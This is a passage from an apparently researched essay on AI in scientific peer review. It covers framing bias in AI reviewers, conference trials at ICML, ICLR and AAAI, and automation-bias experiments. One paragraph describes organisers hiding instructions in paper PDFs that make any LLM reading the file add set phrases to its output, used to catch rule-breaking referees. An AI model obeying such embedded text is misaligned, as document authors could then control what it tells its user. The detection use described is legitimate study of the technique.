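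AI reviewers most clearly outperform humans at finding planted errors. The Polish news site GeekWeek, in *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors that researchers had inserted into three papers on clinical trials. When 607 human referees reviewed the same papers in 2008, they found 27%. The computer scientist Nihar Shah calls the comparison somewhat unfair because a referee may stop after finding one fatal flaw, while an LLM keeps looking.

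The best current AI reviewers can therefore write reviews that many experts value more than a colleague's, but these reviews may still show framing effects. Suppose an AI reviewer makes five criticisms of a cautiously worded paper and only three of a boldly worded version of the same paper, and all eight are correct, significant and well supported. A scientist who saw either review would rate it highly. Judges in quality studies can't detect the framing effect because it is the difference between the two reviews, and they never see both.

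Most of these studies also assess the reviewers' criticisms but not their verdicts. Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked their AI reviewers for criticisms and supporting evidence, and the Harvard service tells its experts not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. An AI reviewer could find every flaw in a paper and still judge those flaws less harshly when the authors sound confident. Finding more errors should reduce the influence of general impressions, but it evidently doesn't eliminate it. GPT-5.5, whose judgement King and Worthington relied on, still scored confident versions slightly higher in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' audit.

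Better AI reviews could even increase the bias in the final score, because referees have good reason to rely on them more. If the invented framing effects stayed at 0.2 and 0.5 points and referees read the paper the same way, raising the reliance weight from 0.3 to 0.6 would increase the joint shift from 0.29 to 0.38 points.

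## Randomised trials and official pilots at conferences

A conference can separate the effect of AI help from the habits of the referees who choose it by deciding at random which referees have it. ICLR did this for its 2025 conference, and ICML did something close to it in 2026. AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so it had no papers for comparison.

### Two rules for referees at ICML 2026

ICML gave each referee one of two rules about using LLMs, rather than an AI review, and Kim and colleagues compared the results. The conservative policy banned LLMs at every stage, apart from those built into tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let referees use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their own prose. Referees could not ask it to assess the paper's quality, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or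 draft the review.

If everyone had followed the rules, no referee would have seen an AI's verdict on a paper. An LLM could still have influenced referees in a smaller way, because its explanation of a boldly worded paper may also be boldly worded.

The organisers chose these policies after surveying past referees. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post that calls the scheme absurd, points out that only 74 of the 500 people sent the final survey answered it. Authors could require the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. About half the referees would accept either policy, a third preferred the permissive one and the rest preferred the conservative one.

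Kim and colleagues randomised twice within the limits of these preferences. First, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and randomly moved 1,686 of them to the conservative policy, leaving the other 15,191 under the permissive one.

| | Moved to the conservative policy | Left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
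| Mean referee confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Scores, decisions and average confidence were almost the same. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed half of the difference in ratings.

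In the second randomisation, the researchers assigned 1,008 referees to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. These referees would accept either policy, and their assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. For 940 papers, they had at least one review from each group, so they could compare reviews of the same paper. Scores under the permissive policy were 0.002 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071), and referees' confidence differed by 0.004 points. Reviews were again longer, by 199 characters, but area chairs did not rate them higher. The confidence interval for the area chairs' ratings includes the small advantage found in the first comparison, so the two results don't conflict.

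Referees' own accounts were much more positive. Of those who had used an LLM and answered the survey, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews and 57.2% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations. Either they overestimated these benefits, or the policies changed too few referees' behaviour for the benefits to show up in the averages.

### How far the policies changed behaviour

Comparing policies shows the effect of AI help only to the extent that the policies changed how much help referees used. Three measures of that change give conflicting results.

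The organisers ran their own check by hiding instructions in the PDFs of papers under the conservative policy, telling any LLM that read the file to include two particular phrases in its output. A review that contained both phrases almost certainly contained text from an LLM. The check flagged about 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, and the conference rejected 497 papers by 398 of the referees it caught. The same check flagged about 2.9% of some 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, where a flag carried no penalty. It misses referees who put an LLM's opinion into their own words, and some survey respondents called it "already obsolete" because newer models could get around it.

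In the anonymous survey, 91.5% of referees under the permissive policy reported using an LLM, compared with 22.5% under the ban. This difference of 69 percentage points may overstate the policy's effect, because most respondents had not been randomised and many had the policy they had asked for. Some referees under the ban may also have used an LLM without admitting it.

The detector Pangram suggests a much smaller change. Kim and colleagues ran it on 500 reviews from each of the two randomised groups of referees. It classed 48.2% as human-written under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive one, a difference of about 13 percentage points. Pangram also found signs of AI in about half the reviews by referees who were not supposed to use it. Some of these may be false alarms, but the Pangram and survey results together make it unlikely that most referees under the ban worked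 without AI.

Some referees under the permissive policy also broke its rules, with 36.5% reporting at least one forbidden use in the survey. About a quarter had brainstormed feedback or questions with an LLM, 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% had asked it for the paper's strengths or weaknesses. The policy did not mention checking technical correctness, for which 40.7% had used an LLM. So some referees got an AI's judgement of the paper, but permitted uses such as polishing and explanation were more common.

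### What the null result leaves open

The following rough calculation is made here and does not come from Kim and colleagues. Suppose the permissive policy affected scores only in the 12.8% of reviews that Pangram would have classed as human-written under the conservative policy but not under the permissive one. The average difference across all reviews is then

difference in average score = 0.128 × average effect on the reviews that changed

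Dividing the ends of the confidence interval by 0.128 gives −0.52 and 0.55. The trial's result is therefore consistent with AI help having lowered or raised the scores in those reviews by about half a point on ICML's six-point scale, which is enough to matter for a borderline paper.

This calculation assumes that Pangram classifies reviews correctly, that no referee used more AI because of the ban, and that the policy affected scores only by changing AI use. It also treats the 12.8% as exact. With 500 reviews in each group, the true difference could be from about 7 to 19 percentage points, which would put the limit between roughly 1.1 and 0.4 points.

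If the survey is right and the policy changed LLM use by 69 percentage points, the limit falls to about 0.1 points. But that limit would apply to the average effect over every kind of use, including many reviews in which an LLM only corrected the grammar. The average could be small even if the effect was large among the few referees who asked an LLM for a verdict.

The comparison of papers seems more decisive at first. It covers many more papers, and the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written differed by 22 percentage points. The same calculation, using the published means and standard deviations, limits the effect to about −0.1 to 0.2 points per changed review.

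However, the two groups of papers also had different kinds of referee. Papers under the conservative policy went only to referees working under the ban, including those who had asked for it, while the other papers could also go to referees who had asked to use LLMs. If people who like LLMs are already stricter reviewers, their strictness could hide any increase in scores caused by the AI. The comparison of referees avoids this problem because it included only people who would accept either policy.

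The null result is therefore compatible with the extra 0.24 points that Sharma, Joachims and Dean found in AI-assisted reviews of human-written papers at ICLR. An effect of that size in 12.8% of reviews would raise the average by 0.03 points, which is well within ICML's confidence interval, and ICML's shorter scale would make the increase smaller still.

A more basic problem is that the average score can stay the same even when AI help changes how much a paper's framing affects its score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI help raises the scores of boldly worded papers by 0.3 points and lowers those of cautious ones by 0.3. If the two kinds are equally common, the average score doesn't change, but the gap between them grows by 0.6 points in the reviews affected.

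This would also be hard to detect from the spread of scores. If the effect occurred in 22% of a paper's reviews, it would shift the paper's average by less than 0.07 points, while the standard deviation across papers was above 0.7.

Kim and colleagues could look for such an effect by measuring how confidently each paper is worded, then checking whether the permissive policy helped the confident ones more. Confident papers differ from cautious ones in other ways, so a positive result wouldn't prove that the wording was responsible. A negative result would be weak evidence against the effect, because the policy changed AI use so little.

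### Feedback on finished reviews at ICLR 2025

ICLR randomised which reviews received AI help. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that read each selected review alongside the paper and suggested improvements to the review. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026. The system used five instances of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024. Two wrote suggestions, and the others merged, checked and formatted them.

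The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups and, depending on the group, selected none, half or all of each paper's reviews for feedback. There were 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews, and most of the others needed none. About an hour after submitting a review, the referee received a few comments visible only to them and the programme chairs. One referee had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After receiving a comment that the paper already included results for Llama 2, the referee changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

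Of the referees who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the controls. The feedback thus led roughly one referee in six to make a revision they would not otherwise have made. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that referees adopted about 12,000 of the system's nearly 70,000 suggestions.

Two AI researchers then compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This probably overstates the benefit, because the sample included only reviews whose authors had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The revised reviews also tended to be longer, and length alone can make a review look better.

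The feedback barely affected scores. Before the authors replied, 8.1% of referees in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of controls, and the average change did not differ significantly between the groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the rest. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, but with groups of this size the results are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about three percentage points.

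The system gave no opinion of the paper, so we can't conclude that referees resist an AI's opinion. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. It never saw the referee's scores, it had instructions not to comment on remarks about ratings, and its designers did not want it to add new ideas to the review. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, say that the lack of an effect on acceptance is consistent with the system's purpose, since it was not meant to argue for or against the paper.

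The ICLR system made requests, such as asking a referee to name a missing baseline, that express little opinion of the paper. The reliance weight in the joint-shift formula therefore had almost nothing to apply to. The system did read the paper, so it might have questioned criticisms of confidently written papers more often. But it rarely told referees they had misunderstood something, because it had to quote a passage proving the mistake.

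The referees had already scored the paper when they received the AI feedback, which also protected their judgement. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* describes a survey of 51 ICLR referees and interviews with nine of them. One reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Another disliked being criticised by a machine after finishing a draft and said he would not revise it. More experienced referees were less likely to have revised their reviews.

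These accounts are consistent with the trial's unchanged scores, but they come from an unusual sample. More than half of the respondents said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial, so they were probably more engaged than most referees. The researchers tested several links, and the one with experience was only modestly significant.

Many referees also ignored the feedback because they found it generic. One complained that it told him to add more references, and another called it a checklist. Their resistance may therefore reflect the quality of a 2024 model's advice as much as their commitment to a verdict, and better advice might have influenced them more.

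### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI gave people an AI review, without a score, of each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. Biswas and colleagues report that the system examined a paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

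Senior committee members and area chairs could use the AI review when deciding which papers advanced from the first phase to the second. Papers that advanced received more human reviews, and only their authors could respond to all the reviews, including the AI's, before the final discussion. An AI reviewer's mistake was therefore most dangerous in the first phase, when only committee members with many papers to sort could correct it.

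The survey drew 5,834 responses, each about a particular human or AI review. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points they had not considered. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Authors were more enthusiastic about them than committee members were. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond.

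Among committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, which is the most relevant figure for joint review. Another 55.6% said it had not, and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed. Even 13.8% would be a lot of influence across a whole conference, since at one reader per paper it would amount to about 3,200 papers.

The figure is also weak evidence about the people with the most power, because only 129 of the 1,434 responses that committee members submitted about AI reviews came from senior committee members and area chairs. For papers that reached the second phase, the survey opened when the authors' response period began, so referees who answered straight away couldn't have reported any influence from the later discussion, when everyone could see the AI review. Biswas and colleagues also don't report whether the people who changed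 their minds became kinder or harsher.

Every AAAI paper had an AI review, so we cannot tell which decisions would have been different without one. The previous year's conference is a poor comparison because submissions have since roughly doubled and the committee has nearly tripled. If AAAI had withheld the AI review from a random tenth of papers, it would have had a comparison group of about 2,300 and could have checked whether the AI review made decisions more or less favourable.

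### A small study of combined reviews

One study, Livaudais and Iourovitski's *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, directly compares the quality of human, AI and combined reviews, but not their verdicts. It used 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning. In 2024, 60 people wrote reviews, some with one of three AI tools, and 73 others rated the reviews' quality from 0 to 5.

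| AI tool | AI alone | AI and human combined |
|---|---|---|
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Reviews by humans alone scored 3.3. With all three tools, humans and AI together scored higher than either did alone, although with Claude the advantage over the AI alone was only 0.1 points.

Both researchers work at SymbyLabs, which makes Symby, the tool that performed best. This is a serious conflict of interest in a study that depends on subjective ratings. The researchers disclose it and say that the tested version is not for sale, but that similar technology may be in future. They also acknowledge using a convenience sample and not accounting for several reviews sharing the same manuscript, which can make small differences look more certain than they are.

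Raters who knew that AI might be involved gave an average rating of 3.0, while those who didn't gave 3.7. This 0.7-point gap is larger than the 0.6-point gap between human reviews and those combined with GPT-4, and it reflects a framing effect in how people judge reviews. If area chairs react the same way, labelling a review as AI-assisted could reduce its influence, which would lower the reliance weight even if no one had found a fault in the AI's reasoning.

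Referees who were told that their reviews might be combined with AI, whether or not this was true, wrote reviews that scored 3.6 on average, compared with 3.2 for the others. Perhaps they worked harder because they expected to be compared with a machine. If researchers tell only one group about the AI, they could mistake any extra effort for an effect of the AI review.

### What each design held fixed

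None of these conferences or researchers gave referees different wordings of the same paper, but the designs left out other things as well.

| Trial or pilot | What varied | What did not vary, or went unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | The rule on using LLMs | The wording of each paper; what the LLMs told referees went unrecorded |
| ICLR 2025 | Whether the referee received feedback on a finished review | The wording of each paper; no referee received an AI verdict from the system |
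| AAAI-26 | Nothing by design | Every paper had an AI review |
| Livaudais and Iourovitski | Who or what produced the review, and what people heard about AI | The wording of each paper; raters scored only the quality of the reviews |

The NeurIPS 2026 experiment, which randomises referees' access to an LLM, will fill one of these gaps because it records everything the referee types and the LLM's responses. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help the referee had. Researchers could see when a referee asked for an opinion of the paper, how the LLM responded and how closely the final review followed that response. For referees who asked, these records would give a much better estimate of the reliance weight than a detector can.

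The experiment covers only referees and authors who agree to take part, and these volunteers may use LLMs more thoughtfully than people rushing to meet a deadline. The experiment also doesn't change the papers, so we can't tell from its records how the LLM or the referee would have judged a plainer version of the same paper.

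## Experiments on automation bias: when people follow wrong advice, and what reduces it

Laboratory researchers can plant errors in a machine's advice and count how many people follow them, whereas the conference organisers couldn't tell which pieces of AI advice were wrong. Most of these experiments come from aviation and medicine, where a case usually has a right answer. A paper has no correct score, so the most relevant findings for peer review are about how much weight people give to a machine's advice, when they stop checking it, and what makes them check more.

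### From cockpits to a theory of attention

Research on automation bias began with pilots, as computers took over more of their work. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a good reason to be cautious about the ICML survey, in which most referees who had used an LLM said they had verified its output very carefully.

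In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares performance on the same events with and without an aid. The aid, rather than general carelessness, caused people's omission errors. But it also modestly improved their performance on the events where it worked. An AI review could similarly help referees with most papers and hurt their performance on the ones it misjudges.

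In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed these errors to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks tend to monitor an aid less closely when it usually works. The review found this complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their analysis as showing that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under mental strain.

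Goddard and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in their 2012 review of clinical decision support. According to the summary in Liu and Gao's *Trusting the Tool* (2026), the review found that wrong advice leads to commission errors, and that the effect depends on how the system presents its advice and how much effort the advice takes to verify.

This theory would explain why a referee with a deadline might assume that whatever the AI review covers has already been checked, as Bhargava and colleagues fear. When the bias comes from a paper's framing, omission errors are the more worrying kind, because an AI reviewer that makes fewer criticisms of a boldly worded paper gives the referee fewer reasons to look for problems.

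### How strongly wrong advice influences doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. The researchers had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

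| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures give a rough reliance weight. If radiologists adopt the suggestion for a fraction w of the mammograms and otherwise use their own reading, and if that reading is equally accurate in both columns, then the gap between the columns equals w. This gives 0.60 for the inexperienced radiologists and 0.37 for the very experienced ones. Both are well above the 0.15 estimated earlier for referees at ICLR, although the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

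Doctors are also susceptible to errors in a chatbot's written advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a trial of this in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The trial's 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 14.0 percentage points lower on reasoning than the others, after adjustment, and chose the right diagnosis 18.3 points less often.

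These are averages over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the losses in those cases were about 28 and 37 points. The trial had no group without access to the AI, so we can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to reading an AI review. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw the answer of an LLM system called CORA, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to CORA's answer in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, but they also abandoned their own correct answer in 35% of the cases where CORA was wrong (17 of 48).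 This suggests they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not reliably.

Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. Wrong AI advice led them to reverse a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. By the same count, Chanda and colleagues' physicians went from right to wrong in only 23 of 736 decisions (3%). The 35% figure is more relevant to framing, because we want to know what referees do when the AI reviewer's judgement is skewed, rather than how often this changes a decision overall.

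Time pressure did not make these reversals more common in *Stuck on Suggestions*, but when reversals occurred under time pressure, the experts' estimates were further from the truth. Referees' scores are also estimates on a scale, so a hurried referee might move further towards a skewed AI review without being more likely to accept it outright.

Experts doing their own work may be more resistant to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that five of the studies that found this bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Among studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none.

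*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a field trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, is also reassuring. Researchers tried to tell which notes came from doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment, and did little better than chance. Those doctors were probably not copying the chatbot wholesale, but the test could easily have missed a modest change in their judgement.

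Referees are experts with a professional interest in the work, which should make them more resistant to wrong advice than online workers. But a paper is harder to check than a one-page medical vignette, since checking one can take hours and may require knowledge the referee lacks. A reliance weight of 0.3, as in the earlier examples, seems plausible for referees who read a full AI verdict, but none of these experiments measured it.

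### When people reject good advice

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans overall. This is the standard evidence for algorithm aversion, and Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) discuss it in *Bias in the Loop*.

Aversion to AI advice can be more common than automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public, who made an identification and then received AI advice. When the advice contradicted their first answer, both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But the experiment measured only commission errors, so it couldn't detect people who missed a problem because the AI had not mentioned it.

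If an AI review says a comparison is missing and the referee finds it in the appendix, the referee might ignore the rest of the review. This would lower the reliance weight and reduce the AI's framing effect, but the referee would also lose the review's correct criticisms. We shouldn't expect such aversion to give much protection in general, because an AI review can be slightly too kind to a boldly worded paper without making any visible mistake.

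### When disagreeing takes more work

Beck and colleagues tested how people respond when correcting an AI takes extra work. They recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each person checked ten tables. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to enter the correct values.

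The participants who had to enter a value made fewer corrections. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. The extra work therefore made them more inclined to agree with the AI, but it did not lower their overall accuracy, which was 68% compared with 66% for the other participants. This small difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

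Referees face a similar imbalance. Repeating an AI reviewer's objection takes seconds, but dismissing it requires a referee to find the relevant passage and be ready to defend the decision to an area chair. The imbalance is probably larger than in the experiment, where participants spent about 48 seconds on each of the later tables. It would make referees more likely to adopt the AI's criticisms, including the extra ones it makes of cautiously worded papers.

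Whether participants caught an error depended more on the kind of error than on the effort of correcting it. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for reporting emissions. A framing effect is more like this last kind, because a referee can't find it by comparing the review with the paper line by line.

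Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so distrust was a good strategy. When scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms of papers, they judged 86% to be correct, and a referee who distrusted them all would usually be mistaken. It would therefore be risky to conclude from Beck and colleagues' result that conferences should recruit sceptical referees.

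The order of good and bad suggestions made no difference. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest, but both groups treated the later figures alike. This seems to conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' result. The reason may be that participants had to spot the early errors themselves, and those who missed them had no reason to lose trust.

People who correct machine suggestions may also make mistakes that are more alike. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which these mistakes were more systematic and less random than those of people working alone. They warn that agreement between annotators can overstate the quality of their annotations when they all saw the same suggestions. The same can happen with referees who have read the same AI review.

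### Better use of advice means more influence

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the available studies and found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently outperform the LLM alone, though it describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. If people could reliably keep an AI's good advice and discard the bad, the two together would beat either one alone. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM-assisted clinicians do beat unaided clinicians on several diagnostic measures on average, but that the size of the benefit varies a lot and publication bias is a substantial risk.

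Two trials that used the same written cases suggest why the benefit varies. In one, Goh and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that these physicians had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

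Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its conclusions with the clinician's and discuss the differences. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own answers first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The AI alone averaged 87%.

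In Goh and colleagues' trial, clinicians gained 2 points of the AI's 16-point advantage, or about an eighth. In Everett and colleagues' trial, they gained about four-fifths of the advantage when the AI went first and a little over half when it went second. These shares are only a rough guide to the reliance weight because the trials recruited different people. In Goh and colleagues' trial, 32% of the physicians were new to generative AI, compared with 8% in Everett and colleagues' trial.

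The second system is clearly better for diagnosis, but it may also increase framing effects, because a system that helps people use an AI's good judgement may also lead them to adopt its bias. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the framing effect is 0.2 points for the unaided referee and 0.5 for the AI reviewer, and that the AI doesn't change how referees read. A reliance weight of one-eighth then gives a joint shift of 0.24 points, and a weight of four-fifths gives 0.44. A conference that judged an AI review programme only by its accuracy could easily choose the design with the larger framing effect.

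### Judging first

One possible remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function* because it forces people to think about the case for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in 2021, and according to Liu and Gao's summary, the evidence shows that it reduces over-reliance.

Everett and colleagues directly tested whether clinicians should judge a case before or after seeing the AI's advice, but not whether judging first protects them from bad advice. The 3-point advantage for seeing the AI first was not statistically significant, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On final diagnoses and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference. But the AI was usually better than the clinicians, so anchoring on it would have raised their scores,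 and could have lowered them if the AI had been wrong more often.

Judging first took slightly longer, 688 seconds per case versus 631. The difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, which increased it to 92 seconds. Participants did not seem to mind the extra step: 98% of those who judged first enjoyed working with the tool, compared with 96% of the others. But they had volunteered for a study of AI, and busy referees may be less patient.

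People can still follow wrong advice after giving their own answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians all answered first, yet they abandoned a correct answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the scores for final diagnoses and next steps fell in 8% of cases after clinicians consulted the AI, though they rose in 36%. At ICLR, referees who had already submitted reviews barely changed their scores after receiving AI feedback, but that feedback contained no verdict on the paper.

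The AI can also anchor on the human's answers. In Everett and colleagues' study, when clinicians entered their own answers with the case, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its analysis included all three of the diagnoses that clinicians had given for the same case only 3% of the time. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers, but evidently didn't always do so.

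If a referee pastes a draft review into a chatbot and asks for a second opinion, the chatbot may therefore just repeat the referee's own opinion. If the abstract's confident wording had impressed the referee, the chatbot's agreement would look like independent confirmation. Referees who want a second opinion should give the chatbot the paper without their draft, and journals can run that check for them.

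Having referees judge a paper before seeing the AI's advice should suit peer review, because they have to read the paper anyway. The main drawback is that the AI can't save them time during that first reading. But a referee's first score already includes their own framing effect, so judging first can at best keep out the AI's framing effect.

### Explanations and citations

Explaining advice can make people rely on it more, even when it is wrong. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Liu and Gao note that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easier than solving the problem alone.

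Chanda and colleagues' results suggest how this happens. They asked physicians to judge whether CORA's citations supported its answer, regardless of whether the physicians thought the answer was correct.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

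Physicians had good reason to trust supported answers more, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation and on 65.8% of the others. This trust misled them when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it.

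Requiring AI reviewers to cite passages from the paper should help referees catch false statements, but it could make a skewed judgement more persuasive. If an AI reviewer says that a paper doesn't compare its method with a particular rival, the referee can quickly check by searching for the rival's name. But when the AI calls the evidence "compelling" and quotes a confident sentence from the results section, the quotation is accurate and still adds to the favourable framing.

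### Accountability, training and warnings

Making people accountable has had disappointing results. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who personally felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. ICML's rule that referees are responsible for every word of their reviews imposes accountability from outside, so we shouldn't assume that it makes them check more. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also had no meaningful effect, though it was only £0.75.

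In another flight experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A warning to double-check the AI is easy to follow when the AI makes a claim, but the warning doesn't tell people where to look when the AI has missed something. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) likewise argue that training doesn't address every cause of behaviour that looks like over-reliance. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' experiment had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, though, so the course may still have helped.

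In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. The crew members worked together, whereas referees usually write their reviews separately. This ought to make referees more independent, unless they have all read the same AI review.

An AI can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm overall but more false negatives, meaning that they more often missed a condition that was present. An AI reviewer that left out its less certain criticisms might likewise spare referees false alarms but make them more likely to miss real flaws.

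Warnings about specific cases are more promising than general ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the judgements of three LLMs from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show how much of this difference came from the case-specific rating and how much from the general accuracy figure.

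A journal could easily copy this by having other LLMs rate each AI review before referees read it. That would probably catch false claims, such as a claim that a comparison is missing when it is in the appendix, but it is much less likely to catch a framing effect. The planted errors were in one model's advice, so the other models could recognise them, whereas all six AI reviewers in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' audit preferred confident wording. Three LLMs with the same preference could well give a green light to a review that was too favourable to a boldly worded paper.

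## Experiments in which the machine's advice was biased

Most experiments on automation bias plant unrelated errors in the machine's advice. They show how often people follow bad advice, but not whether a consistent preference in the advice carries over into people's decisions. A few researchers have tested advice that errs in one direction, for example by favouring White job applicants or overdiagnosing pneumonia in elderly patients. A framing effect is also a consistent error in one direction, so these studies are the closest existing evidence on whether referees pass on an AI reviewer's bias.

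Their results also allow a simple measure of how much bias gets through:

share passed on = (bias of people with the AI − bias of people alone) / (bias of the AI − bias of people alone)

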